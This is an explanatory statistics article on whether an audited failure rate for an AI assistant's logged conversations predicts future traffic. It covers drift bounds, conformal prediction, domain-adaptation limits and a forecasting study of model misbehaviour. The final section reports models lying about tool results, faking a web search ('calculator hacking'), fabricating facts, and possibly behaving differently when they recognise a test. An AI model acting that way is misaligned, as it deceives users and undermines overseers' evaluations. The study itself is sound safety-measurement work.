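| The assumed source | s²/n | 0.057706 |
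| Next month | s²(1/n + 1/M) | 0.057715 |

The standard errors differ only in the fifth decimal place, so someone who looked only at the margins of error would think the three claims were equally secure.

Wu and colleagues point out that the wider interval for the source requires no extra labels, because an analyst can estimate everything in the formula from the grades already in hand. The auditor can therefore produce this interval without learning anything new about the source. The proof assumes that the items are independent draws from a single distribution. In one of the paper's examples, policymakers want to describe everyone affected by a natural disaster, so they survey part of a sample of residents chosen to represent that group. Last month's traffic consists of whatever people happened to send, and nobody chose it to represent a wider group.

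*AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (2025) is a careful example of how to state which data an estimate covers. Researchers had GPT-4o classify 12,294 medication entries in a health database, graded a sample of its answers, and estimated how many of the whole set were at least mostly correct. They used finite-population formulas to make clear that they were describing only those 12,294 entries, even though the ordinary formulas would have given practically the same result.

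A small sample also makes it hard to see how strong the assumption is. The auditor who graded the entire log found 10,000 failures. If next month's conversations come from the same source, the formula gives a 95% range of roughly 9,700 to 10,300 failures. That range is implausibly narrow, because a school holiday or a popular new feature could move the count by far more than 300. With only 3,000 graded conversations, sampling error makes the range so wide that a reader wouldn't notice the problem.

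If the future month has few conversations, the ceiling on its failure rate is higher, because chance alone can push the rate well above the long-run average. Suppose the hospital expects 1,000 conversations and is willing to treat them as exchangeable with the auditor's sample. The ceiling is then 2 failures, or 0.2%, twice the ceiling for the log.

### When months differ

All three formulas treat a conversation from the same month as no more informative than one from any other. Graubard and Korn (2002), in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*, found that when a survey draws people in clusters, the standard formulas can dramatically understate the uncertainty about a superpopulation, even if the survey reaches only a small fraction of the people. The auditor's cluster is the month. She has graded 3 of every 10,000 logged conversations, so the log looks almost infinite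 beside her sample, but all the conversations she graded come from one month.

Suppose that a system's monthly failure rate varies around a long-run average of 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between months, and that the months vary independently. An auditor grades 100,000 conversations from one month. Her sampling error is about 0.02 points, so she can state that month's rate very precisely. To forecast the next month, she has to allow for this month having been unusual and for the next one being unusual too. Writing τ for the standard deviation between months, the variance of her forecast error is

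$$2\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{M}$$

and its square root is about 0.28 points, nearly thirteen times the sampling error. Grading the whole log would leave it at 0.28. A rough 95% range for the forecast would extend 0.56 points either side of her estimate, which is more than the failure rate itself.

One month of logs can't show any of this, because it gives only one monthly rate, and measuring spread takes at least two. The auditor could look at how the rate varied from day to day, but days in the same month share a model version, a season and most of their users, so daily rates may be close together even if monthly rates are not.

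Her forecast would be better if she spread the same 100,000 grades over several months. If she divides them evenly among K past months and forecasts the next month from their average, the between-month part of the variance falls from 2τ² to τ²(1 + 1/K). The forecast error is then about 0.23 points with three months and 0.21 with twelve. It can't fall below 0.2 points, because the coming month will itself depart from the average, however well she knows it.

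Several months of samples also let her estimate τ, though not precisely. If twelve monthly rates were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.14 to 0.34 points. With three months and the same standard deviation, it would run from 0.1 to almost 1.3. If none of the samples contained any cases, she could not estimate τ. Twelve such samples of 3,000 would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on each month's rate taken separately, but they would not show how much the rates varied below that bound.

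Calibrating electrical resistors involves the same gap between a repeatable measurement and a safe prediction. Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, described a certificate from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) that gave a resistor's value as correct to within 0.005%. That tolerance was 50 times as wide as the variation in the Bureau's own repeated measurements. The extra width allowed for change in the resistor after its return to the owner and for doubt about the international unit. The factor of 50 came from years of experience with similar resistors and could not have been found by re-measuring in the laboratory. Deming used "certificate" for a prediction and "report" for a record of how the apparatus behaved during the test, so in his terms the auditor's finite-population certificate is a report.

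Deming also described when prediction from past data is sound. A process is in statistical control if its results behave like random draws from a bowl of well-mixed numbered chips, and one can then set valid limits for the next hundred or thousand observations. This is the superpopulation premise again, but here a factory must achieve it and demonstrate it. The test Deming cited, from his mentor Walter Shewhart, required at least 100 readings taken over time. An auditor using monthly failure rates as readings would need more than eight years of logs. With daily rates, she would need a little over three months, but she would learn less about changes that take months to develop.

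The order of the observations matters for predicting next month, but the usual summaries discard it. Deming pointed out in 1975 that swapping any two observations doesn't change the mean or the variance, so he advised people to plot results in sequence before calculating anything. Suppose a sample of 3,000 contains six failures, all from the last seven days of a thirty-day month. The ceiling calculated for the log is the same as if the failures had been scattered across the month. But if traffic was even over the month and failures were unrelated to time, all six would fall in the final week in only about one in 6,000 such samples. The auditor should suspect that something changed that week, and that next month may look more like it than like the month as a whole.

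### The dispute over imaginary populations

Some statisticians reject the idea of a superpopulation. Berk and Freedman (2001) argue in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Their example is a study of the women living in a shelter for victims of domestic abuse. A researcher who wants to know how many current residents would like a restraining order can ask them all, and then has no sampling uncertainty to report. Researchers who want to draw wider conclusions often treat the residents as a random sample of all the women whom the same social forces might have brought to the shelter. Berk and Freedman object that this wider group exists only by assumption and that nobody drew a sample from it.

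This objection applies to the auditor's forecast but not to her first claim. The population in the first claim is a file on a server, and she sampled it at random. The forecast relies on the added premise, where the source is the set of all conversations that might have taken place, and no one can list that set or draw from it.

Their second objection is that ordinary formulas assume independence, but events in social processes are seldom independent. They imagine a probation officer who becomes stricter after citing someone for a violation, so that the chance of a citation is 50% after a case that led to one and 10% after a case that didn't. In a sample of 100 cases with 17 citations, the textbook standard error is 0.038, but the correct one is 0.058. If the officer instead compares each case with one of the previous four, the correct figure is 0.062. The correlation between neighbouring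 cases is then only about 0.12, which an analyst could easily miss. AI traffic can be linked in similar ways, for instance when one user finds a prompt that makes the assistant misbehave and posts it for others to try. Such links don't affect the claim about the log, but they make s²/n too small, by an unknown amount, for a claim about the source.

The oldest reply is that people who act on data must draw conclusions that go beyond them. In *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, Deming and Stephan (1941) accepted that one purpose of a census is to count the population on a given date, and that this count must be complete. But they argued that even a complete census is only a sample when it is used for scientific generalisations or decisions about what to do, because it describes the past and the decisions concern the future. Deming wrote in the same year that a complete count of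 last month's production is still a sample, only larger than a partial count, because the same machines might have produced something slightly different.

That explains why people want a superpopulation, but it doesn't show that any given one is real. The auditor has a better answer, which is that next month's conversations will be as real as last month's, and anyone with access can count them when the month is over. Exchangeability lets her state her premise using only these two sets of conversations, without assuming an unseen source behind them. The lottery that assigned conversations to one month or the other is still imaginary, so she must still meet Berk and Freedman's demand to explain why the real process would give the same results as a lottery.

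In *How does inference for next year's data differ...* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman answers a reader who asked why forecasts need to account separately for changes between years. He explains that variation among units within a year is not the same as variation within a unit from year to year, and points to his work with Gary King, in which they fitted a multilevel model with separate terms for the two. This turns part of the question of what inference means when one has observed everybody into a problem of estimating two variances. The calculation with τ is a small model of this type. It gives the forecast an appropriate width, provided that there are enough years or months to estimate the variance over time.

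Multilevel models are also used in AI testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guidance on benchmarks, analyses 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. The evaluator has already asked every question in the set, so the only uncertainty left is the model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next.

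Their multilevel model separates that inconsistency from differences between questions. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. NIST reports that scores on the table task differed more from question to question, while on the logic task the models were less consistent when given the same question again. This distinction matters for predicting scores on new questions, because repeating the old ones averages out a model's inconsistency but doesn't show how much questions differ. Estimating that variation requires more questions, and estimating how much traffic varies between months likewise requires logs from more months.

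The multilevel model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods did, but it required more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. Berk and Freedman's question applies here too, since the people who write a benchmark don't draw its questions at random from a universe of similar ones. NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels for one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A second set written to the same specification might therefore be noticeably harder or easier. The NIST distinction also concerns new questions without specifying when someone will ask them, so an estimate of generalized accuracy is not by itself a forecast for next month.

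Adding a level to the model still requires a premise, but about months instead of conversations. The coming month must now be a draw from the same collection of months as the earlier ones. This is easier to believe because it lets the rate vary from month to month, but it fails if the product changes in a way that none of the earlier months included. Berk and Freedman criticise this approach as strongly as the simpler one. They discuss models that treat separate studies of a crime programme as a random sample of all possible studies, and ask what assumptions about government spending in 2025 such a collection would involve.

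Their practical advice is to use one set of data to predict another and check whether the prediction comes true. They warn against splitting a single set of data in two and predicting one half from the other instead. If the auditor split last month's log at random, the two halves would almost certainly agree, because the random split makes them exchangeable, even if next month were going to be entirely different. To test the premise, she has to write down a forecast, wait until the month is over, and grade a new random sample from it.

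## Ordinary drift and how far it can move a certified rate

The hospital has to decide before the auditor can test her forecast. She can still calculate how high next month's failure rate could go if next month differs from last month by a stated amount. This limit depends heavily on how she measures the difference. Starting from a certified rate of 0.1%, three standard measures give limits of 0.3%, 1.1% and 5.1% for changes that all sound modest.

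### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the mix of inputs, or in how often the same inputs lead to failure. Suppose an assistant fails in 0.4% of personal conversations and 0.1% of all others, and 35% of its weekday conversations are personal. Its weekday failure rate is 0.35 × 0.4% + 0.65 × 0.1%, or 0.205%. On weekends half of its conversations are personal, so the rate rises to 0.25%, although its failure rate on each kind of conversation is unchanged. If the mix stays at its weekday level but a model update doubles the failure rate on personal conversations to 0.8%, the overall rate rises to 0.345%.

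Let P(x) be the share of the log that consists of inputs of type x, and r(x) the failure rate on that type. Let Q(x) and r′(x) be the same quantities for future traffic. The overall failure rate then moves from p to q by

$$q-p=\sum_x\,[Q(x)-P(x)]\,r(x)\;+\;\sum_x Q(x)\,[r'(x)-r(x)]$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the new mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the new failure rates. Machine-learning theorists make the same split when they study models trained on one dataset and used on another. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives an error bound with a separate term for each effect, named covariate shift and posterior drift.

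The auditor can detect a change in the mix of requests by sorting new inputs by topic, without grading any responses. She needs new grades to detect whether the assistant has started to fail more often on the same requests.

If the cause is a model update, she can get those grades early by running last month's inputs through the new version, though the usual limits of a re-run apply. A re-run helps less when the world has changed. Suppose a tax authority moves a filing deadline and the assistant still gives the old one. Only a grader who knows the new deadline would mark that answer as a failure. New tools can bring both kinds of drift at once. If the assistant becomes able to send emails, people will bring it new requests, and a familiar request for help with a letter to a landlord can now end with the assistant sending the wrong letter.

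### How much real traffic changes

Some changes in traffic follow the calendar. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude, that personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by 16 April they had dropped sharply. Anthropic based its earlier reports on seven-day samples and now samples conversations every day. A seven-day sample includes a weekend, but one taken in May would have missed the April rise in tax questions.

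Other changes take months. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic gives several reasons: students in some countries were on winter break, a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users, and coding work was moving from Claude.ai to the API. An auditor could expect the students to return after the break, but she couldn't use the calendar to predict how many casual users would sign up in March.

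Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the change was mostly in how common each known task was. Some still grew quickly, with automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubling their share of API traffic in three months. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, around the week of the sample, so the responses may have changed as well as the requests.

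ChatGPT's mix of uses moved further over a longer period. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that non-work messages grew from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew eightfold. New users account for only part of the shift, since more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages took place within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. An auditor who followed only existing accounts would still have seen most of that growth.

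Among Claude users who joined a year before the February sample, 38% of conversations were about personal matters, compared with 44% among the newest users. This comparison leaves out everyone who joined and then left, and early adopters may always have used Claude more for work, so it doesn't show that anyone's habits changed. It does suggest that a wave of new sign-ups would change the share of personal conversations.

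The trend at ChatGPT seems to have continued. OpenAI reported that the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts stayed in line with past trends in the first quarter of 2026, while its coding tool, Codex, was probably drawing technical work away. The company's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers consumer use from July 2024 to September 2026, long enough to measure how much the mix changed between many pairs of months.

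These figures describe what people asked for and don't measure how often the system failed. To work out how much a shift in the mix of requests changes the failure rate, the auditor must either know how often the system fails on each type of request or assume worst-case failure rates.

### Three limits on next month's rate

Below, p is the failure rate in the log and q is the failure rate in next month's traffic. The auditor has a ceiling on p of about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Each limit on q holds with the same confidence if the stated assumption about drift is true.

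Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failure is an event, so q can exceed p by at most the distance between the log and next month's traffic:

$$q\le p+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.05, next month's failure rate is at most 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. The figure is this high because 5% of the traffic could turn into conversations that always fail. The inequality covers both kinds of drift if the distance compares conversations together with their outcomes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same well-known inequality to bound how far a prediction method's reliability can fall when its data change.

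The auditor can lower this limit if she knows that no type of request fails very often. If the failure rate is at most 2% on every type and stays the same from month to month, moving 5% of the traffic between types adds at most 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1 percentage points, so the limit is 0.2%. But to show that a single type fails at most 2% of the time, she needs about 150 conversations of that type with no failures. To show this for twenty types at once with 95% confidence, she needs nearly 300 of each, or 6,000 in all, which is twice her whole sample.

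A second approach limits the density ratio, which is how many times more common a type of input is in future traffic than in the log. Suppose that no type becomes more than three times as common and that each type keeps its failure rate. Then

$$q=\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)\;\le\;3\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)=3p$$

and next month's rate is at most 0.3%. This limit is much lower because it multiplies the certified rate instead of adding to it. It depends on the assumption that failure rates by type stay the same, which a model update could break. It also requires every type of future input to appear somewhere in the log, since a type absent from the log has an infinite ratio. New user groups and adversaries are the likeliest sources of such inputs.

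Chi-square divergence is less strict about individual types. It is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, weighted by how common each type is in the log:

$$\chi^2=\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)^2$$

A type that grows from 0.01% to 0.3% of traffic is thirty times as common as before, but it adds only about 0.08 to the divergence because it was so rare. If each type keeps its failure rate, the change in the overall rate is the covariance, across the log, between the density ratio and the failure rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ratio is the square root of χ². Failure rates lie between 0 and 1 and average p, so their variance is at most p(1 − p). This gives

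$$q\le p+\sqrt{\chi^2\,p(1-p)}$$

With a divergence of 0.1, the square root comes to about 1.0%, and next month's rate is at most about 1.1%.

The table applies the three formulas to the measured changes in Claude and ChatGPT traffic. The calculations assume that an auditor certified a failure rate of 0.1% for the earlier period and that failure rates within each category stayed the same. They use 50% for Claude's weekend share of personal use.

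| Change in the mix | Limit from total variation | Limit from largest density ratio | Limit from chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weekdays to weekends: personal use 35% to 50% | 15.1% | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| Claude.ai, November to February: coursework 19% to 12%, personal use 35% to 42% | 7.1% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 to June 2025: non-work use 53% to 73% | 20.1% | 0.14% | 1.4% |

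An ordinary weekend therefore has a chi-square divergence of about 0.1 from the weekdays before it, and a total variation distance of 0.15, three times the distance in the earlier example. The density ratio gives the most useful answer in every row. With so few categories, it also gives the exact worst case, in which all the failures were in the category that grew.

Broad categories hide larger changes within them, however, and dividing them more finely can raise all three measures but never lower them. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average May day, so a failure rate certified at 0.1% for May could reach 0.8% on a day like that. For example, suppose tax questions made up 1% of May's traffic, failed 10% of the time, and accounted for every failure. The overall failure rate would be 0.1% in May and 0.8% on a day when tax questions made up 8% of traffic.

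Grading more conversations lowers some of these limits much more than others. If the auditor graded ten times as many and certified a rate ten times lower, 0.01%, the limit for a density ratio of three would also fall tenfold, from 0.3% to 0.03%. The chi-square limit would fall only from 1.1% to about 0.33%, and the total variation limit only from 5.1% to 5.01%.

### Why the auditor can't measure the drift in advance

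All three formulas need Q, the mix of next month's traffic, which nobody has seen yet. Even with inputs from both months, the distance between the two months' distributions is hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate total variation distance without knowing the probabilities that each distribution assigns. Almost every long conversation in chat traffic is unique, so the distance between two months of exact texts would be close to 1 even if nothing important had changed.

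The auditor therefore has to group conversations into types, and her choice of groups affects the result. With narrow groups, such as "questions about late filing penalties", she can more safely assume that the failure rate within each group stays the same. But narrow groups change size more from month to month, and she will have graded few conversations from each. Broad groups, such as "personal", are easier to measure, but their contents can change while their size stays the same.

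She can measure how far the mix moved between past months and assume that the next change will be no larger. If no type's share more than doubled in any month over two years of logs, a limit of three on the density ratio is a cautious guess. This assumption, like the multilevel model's assumption about months, allows for ordinary variation but not for an unprecedented product launch or news event.

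### Giving more weight to recent data

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how much a forecasting method loses when its data drift. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction, so that the interval contains the true value at least, say, 90% of the time. The standard guarantee requires exchangeable data, as the auditor's forecast does. Barber and colleagues let an analyst give each past observation a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. If the observations are independent, the loss of coverage, meaning how far the success rate falls below the promised 90%, is at most

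$$\frac{2\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z_i,Z_{n+1})}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

where Zᵢ is past observation i, wᵢ is its weight and Zₙ₊₁ is the observation to come.

This improves on a single distance between two months because each past observation has its own distance from the next observation. An analyst who expects gradual drift can give older observations less weight. If the distance grows by at most 0.0001 with each step into the past, and each observation has 99% of the weight of the one after it, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. The same weights help after a sudden change, such as a model update. Once there are 300 observations since the change, the loss is at most about 5 points, however different the earlier data were.

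But discounting old data reduces the amount of evidence. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the variance of a weighted method can become very large when the effective sample size is small. If the weights fall by 1% per observation, even an unlimited number of observations provides only as much evidence as about 200 equally weighted ones. With 200 clean conversations, an auditor can't set a ceiling lower than about 1.5%. She would do better to grade many conversations from each day and reduce the weights by day rather than by conversation.

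Barber and colleagues tested the method on two and a half years of Australian electricity records, predicting how much power moved between two states. With a 90% target, the intervals from standard conformal prediction contained the true value only 85.2% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the same records into random order, which made them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%, so the gap came from the order of the data. The gap was largest during a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the transfers were more erratic. Giving more weight to recent records raised coverage on the unshuffled data to 89.0%.

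An increase of 4.7 percentage points makes errors about 50% more common for a method designed to be wrong 10% of the time, but it would make failures 48 times as common if the original failure rate were 0.1%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive penalty can be substantial when the target error rate is extremely low, and they derive a multiplicative version under a stronger assumption about how the data have changed.

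They also point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether drift will make the intervals succeed too rarely or too often. Likewise, drift could lower next month's failure rate or raise it. If the new data bear no resemblance to the old, neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage. The distances in the formula are unknown in practice. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), which studies weights that depend on the data, notes that nobody can compute the corresponding distances from a single stream.

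### Reweighting the log to a new mix

When the auditor knows how the mix of traffic will change, she can adjust for it. Suppose she graded only weekday conversations for the assistant that fails in 0.4% of personal conversations and 0.1% of others, and she wants to forecast its weekend failure rate. Personal conversations will rise from 35% to 50% of traffic, so she multiplies the weight of each one by 50/35, or 1.43, and the weight of every other conversation by 50/65, or 0.77. Her estimate rises from the weekday 0.205% to 0.25%, which is the correct weekend rate if the two failure rates hold.

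Reweighting is sound if the auditor knows the new mix, the log contains enough graded conversations of every type in that mix, and each type's failure rate stays the same. She can learn a weekend's mix from earlier weekends, or wait until the conversations arrive and sort them by topic without grading them. The other two conditions are harder to satisfy.

The failure rates may change, because the mix of conversations within a broad category can change. Anthropic reports that at weekends Claude's users turn from business correspondence and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Suppose a third of weekday personal conversations concern sensitive subjects like these and fail 1% of the time, while the rest fail 0.1% of the time. The average is the 0.4% that the auditor measured. If sensitive subjects make up half of personal conversations at weekends, the personal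 failure rate rises to 0.55% and the overall rate to 0.325%, well above her forecast of 0.25%. If she sorts conversations only into "personal" and "other", the assistant would seem to have got worse at personal conversations. She would need finer categories to see that only the mix had changed.

Sorting by topic may also be too coarse because users differ. Anthropic had Claude judge whether conversations succeeded and found that people who had used it for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among conversations about the same narrowly defined task, the gap was still about 3 points. A conversation can be unsuccessful without breaking any rule, so this isn't direct evidence about failure rates. But it shows that the results can change when many new users arrive, even if they ask for the same things.

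Sample size also limits the forecast. A sample of 3,000 weekday conversations would include about 1,050 personal ones, and four failures among those would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to almost 1%. Reweighting can also give a few conversations a large share of the weight. A standard rule of thumb divides the sample size by 1 + χ², so adjusting for an ordinary weekend reduces 3,000 conversations to the equivalent of about 2,730. But if a type that made up 0.1% of the log grows to 20% of traffic, the auditor has graded only about three conversations of that type, and they determine a fifth of her forecast. By the same rule, her full sample is then equivalent to about 74 conversations.

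If the sample contained no failures, every group has an estimated rate of zero, so there is nothing to reweight. The auditor could calculate a ceiling for each group, about 0.29% for personal conversations and 0.15% for the others, and average them to get 0.22% for the weekend. This is needlessly high because it allows both groups to be at their ceilings at once. Using the density ratio gives a ceiling of 0.14% from the same sample, with higher confidence because it relies on one 95% statement instead of two.

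Barber and colleagues compare their fixed weights with an earlier method by Tibshirani and others, which reweights data by the density ratio, as the auditor's adjustment does. The earlier method can correct for large changes in the mix, but only if the analyst knows the ratio or can approximate it well, and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Fixed weights can handle only small changes, but the analyst doesn't need to know what kind of changes they are.

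### What ungraded traffic can't settle

In general, an auditor cannot check the last condition, that each type keeps its failure rate, just by studying next month's inputs, however closely. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves the underlying result for a program that has to label items from a new source when it has labelled examples only from an old source and unlabelled ones from the new. An auditor with grades for last month and raw inputs for next month is in much the same position.

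They examine three assumptions that people use to justify such a transfer:

- an item has the same chance of each label in both sources (the covariate shift assumption)
- the unlabelled items from the two sources have similar distributions
- some single rule, among those the program can learn, labels both sources accurately

The paper proves that the covariate shift assumption isn't enough, even when combined with either of the other two assumptions. Earlier work showed that those two are enough together, so covariate shift is redundant in this setting.

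The proof for similar distributions uses points on a line. The old source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new source contains only even-numbered points. The points lie so close together that any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each source, so the two sources look nearly identical. The even points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The program receives the same data in both cases, and any label it gives an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

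In the auditor's version, last month's conversations all passed, and next month's are similar in topic and wording but never repeat a text exactly. Next month's could all pass or all fail. The assumption that the same input has the same failure rate is true in both cases, because no input occurs twice. Any forecast of next month's failure rate must therefore be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases.

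No one expects a real system to behave like this, because similar requests usually get similar treatment. But that is a further assumption, and it has known exceptions. For example, a small change in wording can get a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, restates the general point that making two sets of inputs look alike can't supply labels where the old source has no information.

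Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks in which reweighting has opposite effects. It cuts the program's error from 100% to almost zero in one, and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. The program's data can't show which task it has been given, because the tasks differ only in the new source's labels. The auditor's weekend forecast has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the assistant fails in only 0.1% of personal conversations at weekends, the true weekend rate is 0.1%. Her reweighted forecast of 0.25% would then be further from the true rate than the 0.205% she started with.

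More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the two sources are related, the number of examples a program needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new source, which are much easier to collect.

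The 2010 theorems apply only while nobody has labelled anything from the new source. Once next month begins, a single acceptable response rules out the possibility that every conversation fails. To rule out a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need to find no failures in a random sample of about 1,000 new conversations.

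## Tests of whether logged traffic predicts later traffic

OpenAI has run a test much like the one the auditor needs. Its researchers recorded predictions of how often a new model would misbehave, waited until people had used it, and then graded a sample of the new conversations. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has to account for changes in both the model and the traffic between the log and the later period. They also tested how accurate the auditor's method would have been, which assumes that the old model's failure rates will continue.

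### How the test worked

Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from an old model's traffic, discard everything that came after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply, and the share that fail is the forecast. After the release, the same grader judges a sample of the new model's actual replies. If the grader misses some kind of failure both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

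Old conversations have an advantage over purpose-written test questions because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as ordinary use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of genuine conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for standard evaluations.

The study uses 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, which came from days 7 to 21 after the release. Eleven categories concern forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

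Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was just before the release. They amended the registration on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The amendment changed the forecasts but not the categories, the time window or the statistical tests. The team made the final forecasts after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after the amendment.

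The team corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. First, they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. This error had made the old rates look like poor predictors of the new ones, so correcting it weakened the case for the simulation. The second correction improved the forecasts from a rival method based on difficult prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

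Across the three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The average forecast was off by a factor of 1.75. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

The simulation also predicted whether forbidden content would become more or less common, getting the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual evaluation, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly, got 7 right. Three of its six misses were in extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the evaluation could not show a direction.

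A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the old rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time. The original forecasts and the amended ones, before the corrections, also showed no statistically significant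 advantage.

The table gives some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
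| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have inferred from the old rate. They also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose. These two results almost cancel out in the overall score, which gives most weight to common behaviours.

The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and had the direction wrong. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method. A retrospective check showed, though, that a simulation would have revealed the behaviour before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

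They also point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation by construction, because the old rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 of those categories and by less in the others. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change. Still, a company deciding whether to release a model cares most about large changes, and the old rates can't be used to predict them.

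Suppose the auditor had graded 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, found failures at the published rates, and calculated a 95% ceiling for each of the 20 categories. Her ceiling for hate would have been about 24 per 100,000, and the rate under GPT-5.4 was 39. GPT-5.4's observed rate would have exceeded her ceiling in 8 categories, when she should have expected about one if nothing had changed between the two periods. All 20 ceilings could still have been correct for the GPT-5.2 log.

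### Where the errors came from

Flaws in the simulation and changes in traffic can both make a forecast wrong. Williams and colleagues used their re-run of GPT-5.4 on its own traffic to separate the two, which splits the ratio of the observed rate to the forecast into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}}=\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{re-run on new openings}}\times\frac{\text{re-run on new openings}}{\text{forecast}}$$

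The left-hand factor is the environment fidelity error, which comes from the simulation. The right-hand factor measures the effect of changing only the openings, with the same model and simulation. The two can offset each other. If the simulation halves a rate and the old openings double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation must therefore have caused most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, contributing a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

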